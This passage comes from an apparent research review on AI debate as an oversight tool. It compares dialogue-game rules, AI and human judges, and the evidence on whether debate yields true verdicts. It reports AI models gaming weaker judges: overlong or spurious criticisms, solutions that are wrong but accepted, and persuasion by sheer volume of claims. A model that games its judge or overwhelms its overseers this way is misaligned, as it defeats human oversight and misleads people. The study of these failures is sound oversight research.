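Rules about challenges, concessions and burdens of proof can help an overseer only if someone can apply them reliably to real debates. Two teams have given language models the rules of a dialogue game and compared the outcomes with people's judgements. One used Prakken's rules for persuasion dialogues, and the other used a game called DE.

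### The PERSUASIO experiment

Robinson and colleagues ran 192 debates on PERSUASIO, all about the trade-offs of government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. Two models debated each other in 144 of them, a person debated a model in 36, and two people debated in 12. The people were 13 computer science students, who did not know whether their opponents were human.

The models were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each in three configurations. In the base configuration, a single model read the rules, both sides' commitments and the debate so far, and wrote a reply. In the pipeline configuration, one component listed the permitted types of reply, others wrote three candidate sentences of each type, and another chose the most persuasive ones. The third configuration added examples from a database of political arguments.

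One debater argued from the left and the other from the right. The first speaker opened with a one-sentence claim, and the second opposed it. The debate ended in a draw after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes if a person was taking part, unless one debater had conceded the other's opening claim or withdrawn their own.

Robinson and colleagues ranked the 22 debaters with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each debater i a strength θᵢ. The probability that i beats j is exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)). They chose the strengths that best fit the results, counting a draw as half a win for each side.

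A second ranking came from 9,702 judgements by 3,234 crowdworkers. For each judgement, a crowdworker read two four-turn excerpts from different debates and chose the more persuasive of two speakers who had argued for the same political side, or called them equal.

| Debater | Crowd rank | Formal rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, pipeline and database | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, pipeline and database | 2 | 14 |
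| GPT-4o, base | 3 | 4 |
| Grok 3, pipeline | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, pipeline | 5 | 11 |
| Mistral Medium, pipeline and database | 6 | 5 |
| Mistral Medium, pipeline | 7 | 8 |
| Mistral Medium, base | 8 | 2 |
| Grok 3, base | 9 | 12 |
| Student with the best crowd rank | 10 | 20 |
| Student with the best formal rank | 15 | 1 |

The crowd ranked all nine model configurations above every student, but a student came first in the formal ranking. The two rankings agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.410, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

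Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models' polish hides weaker arguments, and that people were much more competitive under the formal rules. They write that people took six of the top ten formal places, but their results table shows five. Model configurations took four of the top five places, and students took all of the bottom eight. The average formal rank was 8.0 for the models and 13.9 for the students. The models therefore beat most of the students on both measures, though by a smaller margin on the formal one.

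### Where the rankings agree

Comparing the debaters two at a time shows where the moderate agreement comes from:

| Debaters compared | Pairs | Same order in both rankings |
|---|---|---|
| A model and a person | 117 | 90 (77%) |
| Two people | 78 | 39 (50%) |
| Two models | 36 | 14 (39%) |
| All pairs | 231 | 143 (62%) |

Both rankings tend to put models above people, but otherwise they agree little. They agree on which of two students was better exactly half the time, as two unrelated rankings would on average. They agree even less often on which of two models was better, the comparison an overseer of AI debate would care about most.

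Some of this disagreement is probably noise. Each student took part in fewer than five debates on average, and many of the 231 possible pairs never debated each other. Mistral Medium's base configuration never debated a person, so its second place comes entirely from debates with other models. Robinson and colleagues report neither confidence intervals nor the number of draws.

The crowd's individual judgements were also noisy (α = 0.188), although left-wing and centrist crowdworkers produced almost identical overall rankings. The ranking from the 447 right-wing crowdworkers was somewhat closer to the formal ranking (α = 0.614).

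The two rankings also measure different things. A formal verdict depends on how a debate ends, whereas a crowdworker saw four turns that might have come from the middle. Crowdworkers never judged who won a whole debate, so the experiment can't show how often people would have disagreed with a formal verdict.

For all three models, adding the pipeline and the database improved the crowd rank and worsened the formal rank, a pattern that looks less like noise. The pipeline chose sentences partly for their tone, clarity and emotional impact, which may explain why the crowd liked them. It also drafted three concessions whenever the rules permitted one, so it often had the option to surrender. It may have lost some formal games for that reason, rather than because its arguments were worse.

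The experiment covers only one topic, which has no agreed answer, so neither ranking can be checked against the truth. Some students said they didn't know the difference between left-wing and right-wing positions. All three models are well behind those available in late 2026.

### What a formal win measures

Robinson and colleagues call the formal ranking a measure of "logical persuasiveness", but PERSUASIO never checks whether a reason supports its conclusion. Each model debater decides for itself whether it has conceded. Robinson and colleagues chose this design because people also recognize for themselves when an opponent has undermined their position. They acknowledge that some models may be too ready to concede and others too reluctant.

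A debater can therefore win because it gave a decisive argument or because its opponent gives in easily. In the debate about the software patch, Ben's reasoned concession and his capitulation would both count as wins for Ana. A verdict based on concessions can't distinguish these cases, which is exactly what an evaluator would want it to do.

The rule also rewards stubbornness. A debater that never concedes or retracts can't lose, however many decisive objections it ignores, and a draw counts as half a win. The models' instructions encouraged this behavior. For example, the pipeline component that chose sentences had a list that ranked concessions and retractions as the least persuasive types of move.

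Models differ greatly in how readily they change their positions. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had pairs of models decide who was to blame in 1,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The models answered at the same time, read each other's explanations and answered again, for up to four rounds. When GPT-4.1 faced Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in 0.6% of the dilemmas and Gemini in 41.2%. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 3.1% and Claude in 28.2%.

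If changing a verdict had counted as a defeat, GPT-4.1 would have looked like a far better debater than the other two models. But the dilemmas were contested, and nothing in the experiment shows that its verdicts were better. Its firmness also depended on the format. When the models answered one after another, GPT-4.1 was strongly inclined to follow verdicts already given by others. Under a concession rule, changing the order of speaking could therefore change who wins, even if the quality of the arguments stays the same.

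Debaters also judge their own chances poorly. In the betting experiment by Prasad and Nguyen, two copies of the same model debated each other without being told their odds. In 35% of debates, both put their chance of winning above 75%, so at least one was wrong.

### Conceding without being convinced

The experiment with DE suggests that people also concede without changing their minds. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo the rules of DE and collected 51 debates. A person argued with the rule-following model in 28 debates, a person argued with ordinary ChatGPT in 10, and two rule-following models argued with each other in 13. People chose their own topics, preferably ones on which they had strong opinions.

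DE's original rules didn't work well with a language model. The model challenged too much, sometimes questioning everything a person said point by point, which is the filibustering Prakken had warned about. The rules also gave too little guidance on when to concede. De Wynter and Yuan limited the model's questions and instructed it to say "I concede" if it ran out of arguments or couldn't refute the other side. People therefore debated a model that played a modified DE and decided for itself when it had lost.

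Of the people who debated the rule-following model, 11% said they had changed their position, compared with 3% of those who debated ChatGPT. This is very weak evidence that the rules made the model more persuasive. If each debate had a different participant, 11% of the 28 people who debated the rule-following model is only three people. One of the ten people who debated ChatGPT would be 10%, so it is unclear where the 3% came from. The rule-following model also had to write down both sides' positions and strategies during the debate, so any difference in persuasiveness may not be due to the rules.

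The experiment also does not show whether the rules made the model harder to beat, because de Wynter and Yuan report conflicting figures. In one place, they say annotators thought the person had won 44% of the debates with the rule-following model and 30% of those with ChatGPT. In another, they give 29% and 50%.

People conceded in 10 of the 28 debates with the rule-following model, and PERSUASIO's rule would count all ten as wins for the model. But only about three people said they had changed their position, so at least seven seem to have conceded without being convinced. Some may have been unwilling to admit that the model had changed their minds. However, participants also complained that its replies came too fast to keep up with, and one said that it "tried to bully me".

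### What a neutral adjudicator would change

Robinson and colleagues suggest comparing their results with those of a separate, neutral adjudicator. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* describes one possible design, in which an independent model rules on each challenge and its reply together. The adjudicator writes no arguments, holds no position and can't see the debaters' assigned personas. It can therefore decide that a reply fails even if the debater who gave it disagrees.

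With these rulings, an evaluator could use Prakken's in/out rule instead of waiting for a debater to surrender. If the adjudicator also ignored surrenders that no argument had prompted, Ana would gain nothing by repeating herself until Ben gave up.

An adjudicator could also name a winner when neither debater concedes, as is normal in oversight research. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend opposite statements for three turns each. The debaters had to keep to their assigned sides, so a rule based on concessions would have made every debate a draw.

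However, an adjudicator applies its own standards. The one in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* has adjustable settings for its systems of logic and ethics, the weight of each and the threshold for a decision. Different settings could produce different winners from the same transcript. The verdict would then depend less on how readily the debaters concede and more on how well the adjudicator reads and weighs arguments.

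Researchers could more easily find out how much readiness to concede affects a ranking by having each debater face an opponent that only repeats its opening claim, and counting the concessions. A debater that concedes to this opponent in a fifth of its debates will give easy wins to everyone else too. The Bradley–Terry model combines how often a debater makes others concede and how rarely it concedes itself into a single number. Researchers could also score the two separately.

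### From a sentence to a verdict

A neutral adjudicator would still need an accurate record of the debate. PERSUASIO uses language models to produce this record in several steps:

1. Classify each sentence as one of Prakken's six types of move.
2. Decide whether its content matches a proposition already on record.
3. Add propositions to the speaker's commitment store or remove them.
4. Check whether the speaker has conceded the opponent's opening claim or withdrawn their own.

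Robinson and colleagues tested the first step on 60 sentences they had labelled by hand, about ten of each type. The three models labelled about two-thirds of the sentences correctly and reached a macro-F1 of 0.60 to 0.62. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and macro-F1 averages F1 over the six types.

The main difficulty was telling challenges ("why?") apart from neutral questions. Excluding challenges raised GPT-4o's score to between 0.76 and 0.78. Conflicting instructions may partly explain the difficulty. They define any demand for justification as a challenge, but also define any question without the word "why" as neutral. For example, "What evidence do you have for that?" is a challenge under the first definition and a neutral question under the second.

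A mistake like this also affects how later sentences are classified. PERSUASIO counts a statement as a reason if it answers a challenge, and as a new claim if it doesn't. So if it misses Ben's challenge, it will also misclassify Ana's answer as a new claim. This can't directly change who wins in PERSUASIO, where only concessions and retractions decide the outcome. But it would make a count of unanswered challenges and the in/out rule much less reliable.

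Next, before adding a claim to a commitment store, the software uses a model to check whether the store already contains that claim or a "semantically similar" one. This check can also go wrong. If Ana narrows her claim about the patch to files under a gigabyte, the software may discard the new claim as too similar to the old one, and the record would not show the change. Robinson and colleagues report no accuracy figures for this step or the later ones.

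*Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) found a related problem in how eight language models keep track of changes in a conversation, such as a customer altering a booking. The old detail continued to influence the models after the customer had replaced it. One test used pairs of dialogues that were identical except for a final cue that determined which of two details was current. The share of pairs in which a model chose correctly both times ranged from 2.7% for a small Qwen model to 72.1% for a large Llama model. A booking is much simpler than an argument, but the result suggests that a debater may keep relying on a claim it has withdrawn. PERSUASIO's separate lists of commitments should help, although its debaters also reread the whole debate, including the withdrawn claims.

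Small error rates add up over a long debate. If software reads 95% of sentences correctly and its errors are independent, it has only a 13% chance of reading a 40-sentence debate without a mistake. Many mistakes would be harmless, but software that mistook one sentence in a hundred for a concession of the opening claim would wrongly end about a third of such debates. PERSUASIO reduces this risk by first labelling a sentence as a concession and then checking separately whether it concedes the opening claim.

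Better definitions might remove many of the errors. *Multilingual Dialogue Generation and Localization with Dialogue Act Scripting* (2025) reports a test in which GPT-4o and two people labelled 105 conversation turns using the same definitions and examples. The two people agreed with each other at a Cohen's κ of 0.844, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. GPT-4o agreed with them at 0.822 and 0.769. The labels were not dialogue-game moves, but the result suggests that PERSUASIO's low scores were not simply due to GPT-4o's limits.

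Newer models also do well on a related task, deciding whether a text argues for or against a thesis. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2 was right 91.9% of the time on arguments from debate websites and 78.0% of the time on a harder set that also included sentences that weren't arguments. Asking the same question in several ways and taking a vote typically improved the models' scores by 2 to 8 percentage points. The remaining errors often involved implicit criticism, complex arguments or matching an argument to the right claim. For example, a debater who replies "And who paid for that study?" is criticizing implicitly, and software that misses the criticism will treat the opponent's claim as unchallenged.

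### How well do judges read a debate?

To test whether AI models could evaluate debates, de Wynter and Yuan first had five professional annotators score the 51 transcripts. The annotators didn't know that some of the debaters were models. They agreed very well on questions such as whether a debater had given reasons, whether the reasons were relevant and whether the debater had dealt with counterarguments (κ = 0.86). They agreed much less about who had won (κ = 0.41).

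This is encouraging for dialogue games, which break a debate into parts of this kind. People who can't agree on a winner may still agree that one debater never answered an objection. It also means we can't expect a formal verdict to match people's choice of winner very closely, because people disagree with one another about who won.

Opinions about the winner can also depend on things outside the argument. De Wynter and Yuan turned the debates into audio recordings and played them to three groups of five listeners. The group that didn't know AI was involved changed position 62% of the time, compared with about 34% for the two groups that knew. The three groups often disagreed about who had won (κ = 0.31). In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which an adviser tried to change a person's answer to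 a reasoning question. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success. When a formal verdict differs from people's opinions for reasons like these, the formal verdict may be better.

De Wynter and Yuan then gave the annotators' task to four models: GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and a version of DeepSeek-R1. The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 0.0 to about 0.6, depending on the model and the question. GPT-4o did best on choosing the winner, at 0.49. That is about as high as the annotators' agreement with one another, though GPT-4o's score is slightly inflated because its choices were compared with the annotators' majority view. On the parts of the debates, where people agreed most, the models did far worse than people.

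The models also had tendencies that would distort a verdict. They named the second speaker, usually an AI model, as the winner 62% of the time on average, while people did so 37% of the time. People called 24% of the debates draws, but no model called more than 4% draws, so a model judge would rarely return a verdict of "not proved". The models chose the debater whose arguments they had scored higher as the winner only 55% of the time, compared with 73% for people.

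*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) compared AI judges with a formal method called QuAD. QuAD starts every argument with the same strength, then raises it for each supporting argument and lowers it for each attacking one, with stronger arguments having more effect. People had already marked which arguments supported or attacked which, so errors in reading the debate couldn't affect the formal scores. Four AI models ranked the arguments from strongest to weakest using only the text.

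On a set of short debates, models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 had an average correlation with the formal ranking of 0.11 with a simple prompt and 0.46 with a prompt that included worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. With the detailed prompt, the correlation was lower for longer debates. For acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*, it was 0.43 for one with 11 arguments, 0.33 for one with 39, and 0.28 for one with 33. These models are old, and newer ones may follow a long debate better.

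A judge's verdicts can correlate poorly with a formal ranking because the ranking is flawed. QuAD gives every argument the same initial strength, so an absurd argument that nobody attacks does as well as a sound one. A judge who noticed the absurdity would agree less with the ranking. Prakken's in/out rule has the same weakness, so an evaluator should look at where a judge and a formal method disagree before deciding which is wrong.

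AI judges can come close to people when they rate speeches one at a time. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models score 631 speeches, each already rated by 15 people. Some models agreed with individual raters as well as the raters agreed with one another. The stronger models tended to rank the speeches as people did but gave lower scores. They also rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of expert human debaters, much as PERSUASIO's crowd preferred the models. But a single speech contains no replies, so these results don't show that a model can track which objections a debater has answered.

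Human and AI judges of the same debates can also reach different conclusions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that they agreed 66% to 68% of the time about COVID-19 claims. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate made human judges more accurate. It also helped some AI judges but seemed to hurt others.

AI judges need to be checked against people even when several of them agree. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) examined AI judges of debates in which the debaters could look up evidence. The judges applied Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, such as the maxim of quality, under which speakers should not say what they believe is false or lack evidence for. The strongest models often agreed with one another, partly because some came from the same family and had similar training data. Their shared verdicts did not reliably match the official evaluation,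 and the gap was largest for the maxim of quality. An AI adjudicator for a dialogue game is therefore best tested against people's labels for individual moves, because agreement with other models may only reflect shared errors and people's choices of winner are too inconsistent to test against.

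## Does following the rules help a judge reach the truth?

Software could label every move correctly, apply the in/out rule correctly, and still return a false verdict. A debate can follow the rules of its dialogue game, reach a verdict that follows from what the debaters said, or reach a true verdict, each without doing the other two.

### A faultless debate with a false verdict

Suppose Ana and Ben debate whether a fridge full of vaccine is still fit to use, with a clinic's manager as the judge. Ana claims that it is. Ben asks why, and she answers that the vaccine keeps if it stays below 8°C and that the thermometer has never shown more than 7°C. Ben objects that the printed log has a three-hour gap on Tuesday. Ana replies that the printer had run out of paper, and that the thermometer's memory gives Tuesday's highest reading as 6°C. Ben checks the memory, finds that she is right and concedes.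 The manager rules that the vaccine is fit to use.

Debaters can follow the rules and still lead a judge to a false verdict. Suppose neither Ana nor Ben knows that the thermometer reads three degrees too low and that the vaccine has spoiled. Ana gives a reason for every claim Ben challenges, Ben concedes only after an argument, and neither of them contradicts themselves. The verdict follows from what they said, but they were relying on a wrong temperature.

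If the manager had remembered that this model of thermometer reads low and ruled against Ana, the verdict would have been true but wouldn't have followed from the debate. A verdict can also be true after a debate that breaks the rules, as it was when Ana politely gave in about the fire door.

A zero-sum game gives Ben a strong motive to expose the thermometer, but only if he suspects it. Many debate experiments use two copies of one model, which are likely to have the same blind spots. Shared false assumptions also caused most of the failed group debates in *M3MAD-Bench*.

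### What a soundness theorem proves

Soundness theorems about dialogues, such as Prakken's result for the in/out rule, show that under certain conditions a dialogue's outcome agrees with the logic of the arguments in it. This is a more modest standard than soundness in ordinary logic, which requires an argument to have valid steps and true premises.

*A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues* (Fan and Toni, 2014) proves several such theorems for conversations between two agents. One agent opens with a claim. After that, each utterance states a rule ("the boy is innocent if he is not proven guilty"), an assumption, or a contrary, which is a statement that would defeat an assumption if established. An agent may also pass.

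Everything the two agents state in a dialogue δ goes into a shared pool, written F_δ. An argument is a chain of rules from the pool that leads back to assumptions or facts. It attacks another argument if it establishes a contrary of one of that argument's assumptions. A set of assumptions is admissible if it doesn't attack itself and attacks every set that attacks it. Fan and Toni also use a stricter standard, the grounded set, which is the smallest admissible set that includes everything it defends. If two assumptions attack only each other, each is admissible by itself, but neither is in the grounded set.

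Their main theorem concerns a focused dialogue, which explores one way of supporting and defending the claim. The claim is grounded in F_δ if the dialogue also meets three conditions:

- It takes up every argument that the pool allows.
- The claim's side has an answer to every complete argument against it.
- DEF ∩ CUL = ∅, where DEF contains the assumptions that the claim's side relies on and CUL contains the opposing assumptions that it defeats. The claim's side therefore can't rely on something it has attacked.

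Fan and Toni illustrate this with two jurors from the film *Twelve Angry Men*. The jurors assume that the boy is not proven guilty. Two arguments attack this assumption, because the boy is proven guilty if either witness 1 or witness 2 is believable. The jurors answer that witness 2 contradicts witness 1, making witness 1 unbelievable, and that witness 2 has poor eyesight. Both attacks fail, so the boy's innocence is grounded.

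However, the jurors use witness 2 to discredit witness 1 and then dismiss witness 2 as well. Under a more careful rule, a contradiction would discredit witness 1 only if witness 2 were believable. Witness 2's poor eyesight would then have removed the only objection to witness 1, and the claim of innocence would have failed. The theorem holds under either rule, because it guarantees only that the outcome matches the rules the jurors stated.

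The guarantee doesn't require honesty either. Fan and Toni point out that an agent may utter "made-up" rules, so a juror who invented the poor eyesight would get the same guarantee as one who remembered it from the trial.

The theorem is still useful for checking a judge. If a judge rejects a claim that is grounded in what the debaters said, the judge either knew something they hadn't mentioned or made a mistake, and an overseer can ask which. Fan and Toni extend the result to dialogues that move between several lines of argument by splitting them into focused dialogues. If one of these meets the theorem's conditions, the claim is grounded in the pool for the whole dialogue, provided that the participants have raised every argument this pool allows. An AI debate with a fixed number of turns will often end before they have done so.

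### How often judges find the truth

Experiments can test whether debate leads judges to true verdicts. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, let the debaters read a science-fiction story that the judge couldn't see. Debate helped, and human judges did better than AI judges. But Elasky and colleagues point out that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too, so some of the benefit came from debaters passing on evidence. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic. It found smaller gains over consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer unopposed.

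In Elasky and colleagues' own experiments, the judge could see the whole problem. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. A stronger model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker model judged whether the proposed solution was right. Debate raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy in three of the five model pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7.3 to 10.0 points.

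Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Elasky and colleagues reviewed the reasoning behind correct verdicts to see how often judges had checked for themselves. In the successful pairings, judges did so in at least 91% of the debates reviewed. In one unsuccessful pairing, the rate fell from 82% under consultancy to 31% under debate, because the judge summarized the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

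Their result on rebuttals weakens the case for dialogue games. When they removed all the later speeches, leaving only the solution and the critic's opening position, judges in the successful pairings reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Rules about answering challenges, conceding and retracting mostly govern those later speeches, which rarely changed the outcome. Scoring debaters on those rules would therefore have done little to improve the verdicts, though it might still have identified bad solutions, since a proposer who can't answer an objection may be wrong whether or not the judge needs to see the failure.

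Carro and colleagues tested human judges on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They selected judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate about them, and chose again. The study covered 507 human decisions in five conditions, including consultancy and group discussion.

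| Condition | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three gains from debate were statistically significant. However, the single judges started well below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, so some of their improvement could have come from abandoning a false belief without finding a good reason for the true one. Their final accuracy of 57.6% would also be far too low for an overseer to rely on one person's verdict.

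AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not statistically significant. Discussion among AI judges could also lead them away from the right answer. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time.

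### What these studies can't tell us about rules

None of these experiments scored how well the debaters followed the rules of a dialogue game. Elasky and colleagues came closest, but they scored the judge's conduct, which a record of the debaters' moves doesn't include. Carro and colleagues told debaters to keep to a coherent line of argument and use at most 100 words a turn. Every debate had those instructions, so the results can't show whether they helped.

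The improvement over consultancy shows that hearing an opponent can help, but not that an orderly exchange helps more than a disorderly one. The debates that misled Carro and colleagues' judges may have been full of dodged questions or as orderly as the others. If they were as orderly, an overseer could not have used a dialogue-game score to spot them.

### Why a judge's impression is a weak check

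Experiments on persuasion give reason to doubt that judges without such a score would notice when a debater is misleading them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people discuss British policy questions with either an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to research them in advance. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something else. AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

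The AI systems replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. By then the debaters had also been coached, and the AI system's advantage over them disappeared.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

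Unlike in AI debate, nobody in these conversations argued the other side, the policy questions had no right answers, and the listeners weren't trying to reach a correct verdict. The limit also changed both length and speed, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of claims. Still, a judge who feels well informed after a debate may be reacting to how much the debaters said, and that feeling does little to protect them from false claims.

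### Can rules deal with quantity?

Giving the other side an equally fast AI system doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticizes her solution. A weaker model judged whether Alice's answer was right, and its votes determined both players' rewards. In early runs without a length limit, Bob's criticisms grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long criticisms.

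A simple rule about form, limiting criticisms to between 50 and 150 words, stopped the critic from fooling the judge and made the training useful. The judge stayed accurate for much longer than in ordinary training, where Alice had no critic and learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded her directly for correct answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the possible improvement. Kenton and colleagues note that the limit also stops a critic from explaining a complicated objection properly.

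Some rules in dialogue games make it harder to answer an opponent who makes many arguments. Under Prakken's in/out rule, Ana's claim survives if any one of her arguments for it does, so if she gives 37, Ben has to defeat them all. Walton and Krabbe's permissive game requires him to respond in his next turn to everything she has asserted. If she makes six claims in one speech and he has 150 words, he gets 25 words for each.

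Prakken's strict relevance rule works better, because it stops Ana from adding arguments while she is ahead. She can still save her other arguments for later and use up the turns, so the debate also needs a limit on how many arguments she may try. The proof standards in Gordon and Walton's model also remove the advantage, because extra weak arguments don't affect the result.

A dialogue game could also limit the number of claims instead of the number of words. When Hackenburg and colleagues analysed the two together, they found that the number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words. A limit on claims would leave Bob room to explain one difficult objection at length. Debaters would respond by packing several claims into one sentence, so the software would have to separate them reliably.

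A formal record of the debate doesn't change the judge's impression if the judge still reads everything. An overseer could have software use the record to select what the judge sees, such as only the claims on which the outcome depends. But the judge then can't tell whether the software has left out a claim that matters.

### Evidence of truth, or a surface to imitate?

When nobody can check an answer directly, the debaters' conduct may be some of the best evidence available. A false claim gives a capable opponent something to attack, so its defender should more often have to dodge a question or contradict an earlier statement. This evidence can help even if it isn't conclusive. Suppose judges are right in 70% of debates, and the record is clean in 80% of the debates they get right and 50% of those they get wrong. A clean record then raises the chance that the verdict is right from 70% to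 about 79%.

But that calculation assumes debaters aren't trying to produce clean records. Suppose developers reward clean records in training, and debaters learn to produce them in 95% of debates with right verdicts and 93% of debates with wrong ones. Many more records would be clean than before, but a clean record would leave the chance of a right verdict at about 70%.

There are signs that trained debaters would learn this. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win over the judge with spurious criticisms. Such a criticism has the form of a proper objection, so a program that counted objections would credit it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports a related problem in models without such training. These models were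 more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed, but their arguments against their own beliefs got higher quality ratings.

Some features of a debate are easier to fake than others. Ana can give a reason for every claim on her own, but whether an objection stays unanswered also depends on Ben, who gains by finding one she can't answer. A score should therefore give more weight to how claims held up under attack than to how well each speech appears to follow the rules. Kenton and colleagues' results give this some support, since the judge stayed accurate while both players were learning to win. But the protection depends on the opponent, and it fails if Ben shares Ana's mistake about the thermometer or if her claim rests on an obfuscated argument.

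### The missing experiment

Researchers could test much of this with debates on questions whose answers they know. People who don't know the answers would label the moves, and a program would calculate a score from contradictions, unanswered challenges and concessions made without grounds. The researchers would then test whether the score predicts which verdicts are wrong.

Researchers could start with the data Carro and colleagues have published. It includes more than 75,000 decisions by AI judges but only 200 distinct debates, and researchers can learn little from many judgements of one debate about whether scores predict errors in others. A convincing test would need more debates. If judges erred in 37% of debates with good scores and 47% of those with bad ones, researchers would need about 380 debates in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

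Easy questions could make rule-following seem to help judges even if it doesn't, because they may lead to both fewer rule violations and more correct verdicts. Comparing the two debaters within each debate avoids this problem, since both face the same question. The rule-following score is informative if the debater defending the false answer scores worse in, say, 70% of debates, but not if the figure is close to 50%, as it would be by chance.

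The score should also warn of wrong verdicts better than simpler measures do, such as the length of the speeches or the judge's own confidence. Carro and colleagues combined the human judges from their debate and discussion groups and found that 61.3% chose the right statement after reading the debate. Among judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74.0% did. A dialogue-game score that can't improve on 74.0% would not be worth the work of labelling every move.

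To test whether the score also improves verdicts, researchers could take the debates in which a debater ignored an objection, require an answer in a random half of them, and compare the judges' accuracy between the two halves. The result from Elasky and colleagues suggests that requiring answers might make little difference on tasks the judge can check independently. It might matter more for Carro and colleagues' human judges, who had to rely on what the debaters told them.

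In the last stage, researchers would train debaters with the score as part of their reward and repeat the test on new questions. They would need to check whether a bad score still predicted a wrong verdict, because the score should rise during training and the rise itself would prove nothing.

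## Do other measures of debate quality do better?

A dialogue-game score would also have to compete with other measures of debate quality. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) present the most developed of these in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*. They designed it for multi-agent debates on questions without an answer key, such as how a city should plan for floods. The measure draws on theorists of deliberative democracy, who judge a discussion by how people reach agreement as well as whether they do. These theorists think participants should be willing to change their minds, respond to each other's reasons and keep disagreeing long enough to learn something, and that no one participant should dominate.

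### Scoring how opinions move

In the policy debates, each agent states a position x in every round, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A language model reads each message in context and gives its reasoning a score q between 0 and 1. The four measures mainly follow the agents' positions, while CARA compares the reasons they give.

Engagement is the average size of the changes in position, weighted by the quality of the reasoning. For A agents and T rounds, with a sum over every agent and every round after the first, it is:

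Engagement = Σ q·|xₜ − xₜ₋₁| / (A(T − 1))

Responsiveness measures whether agents move towards the rest of the group. An agent's update from xₜ₋₁ to xₜ counts if |xₜ − μ| < |xₜ₋₁ − μ|, where μ is the average position of the other agents in the previous round. Updates with better reasoning again get more credit.

Influence asymmetry measures domination. An agent earns credit whenever another agent moves closer to the position it held in the previous round, and the amount is the q of the agent that moved. If pₐ is agent a's share of all the credit, then:

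Influence asymmetry = 1 − H(p)/log A, where H(p) = −Σ pₐ log pₐ

The result is 0 if all agents have equal influence and 1 if one agent has all of it.

Balance measures whether agreement develops gradually. It uses the spread of opinion, which is the standard deviation of the agents' positions. C_max is the largest fall in the spread in any one round, C_total is the fall from the first round to the last, and V is the number of times the spread switches between shrinking and growing. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

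Balance = (1 − C_max/C_total) × (1 − V/(T − 2))

Suppose Ana and Ben discuss whether a city should ban building on its coast. Ana starts strongly in favour and Ben strongly against. The table shows two ways they might come to agree.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual: Ana, Ben | 2, −2 | 2, −1 | 1, −1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Gradual: spread | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
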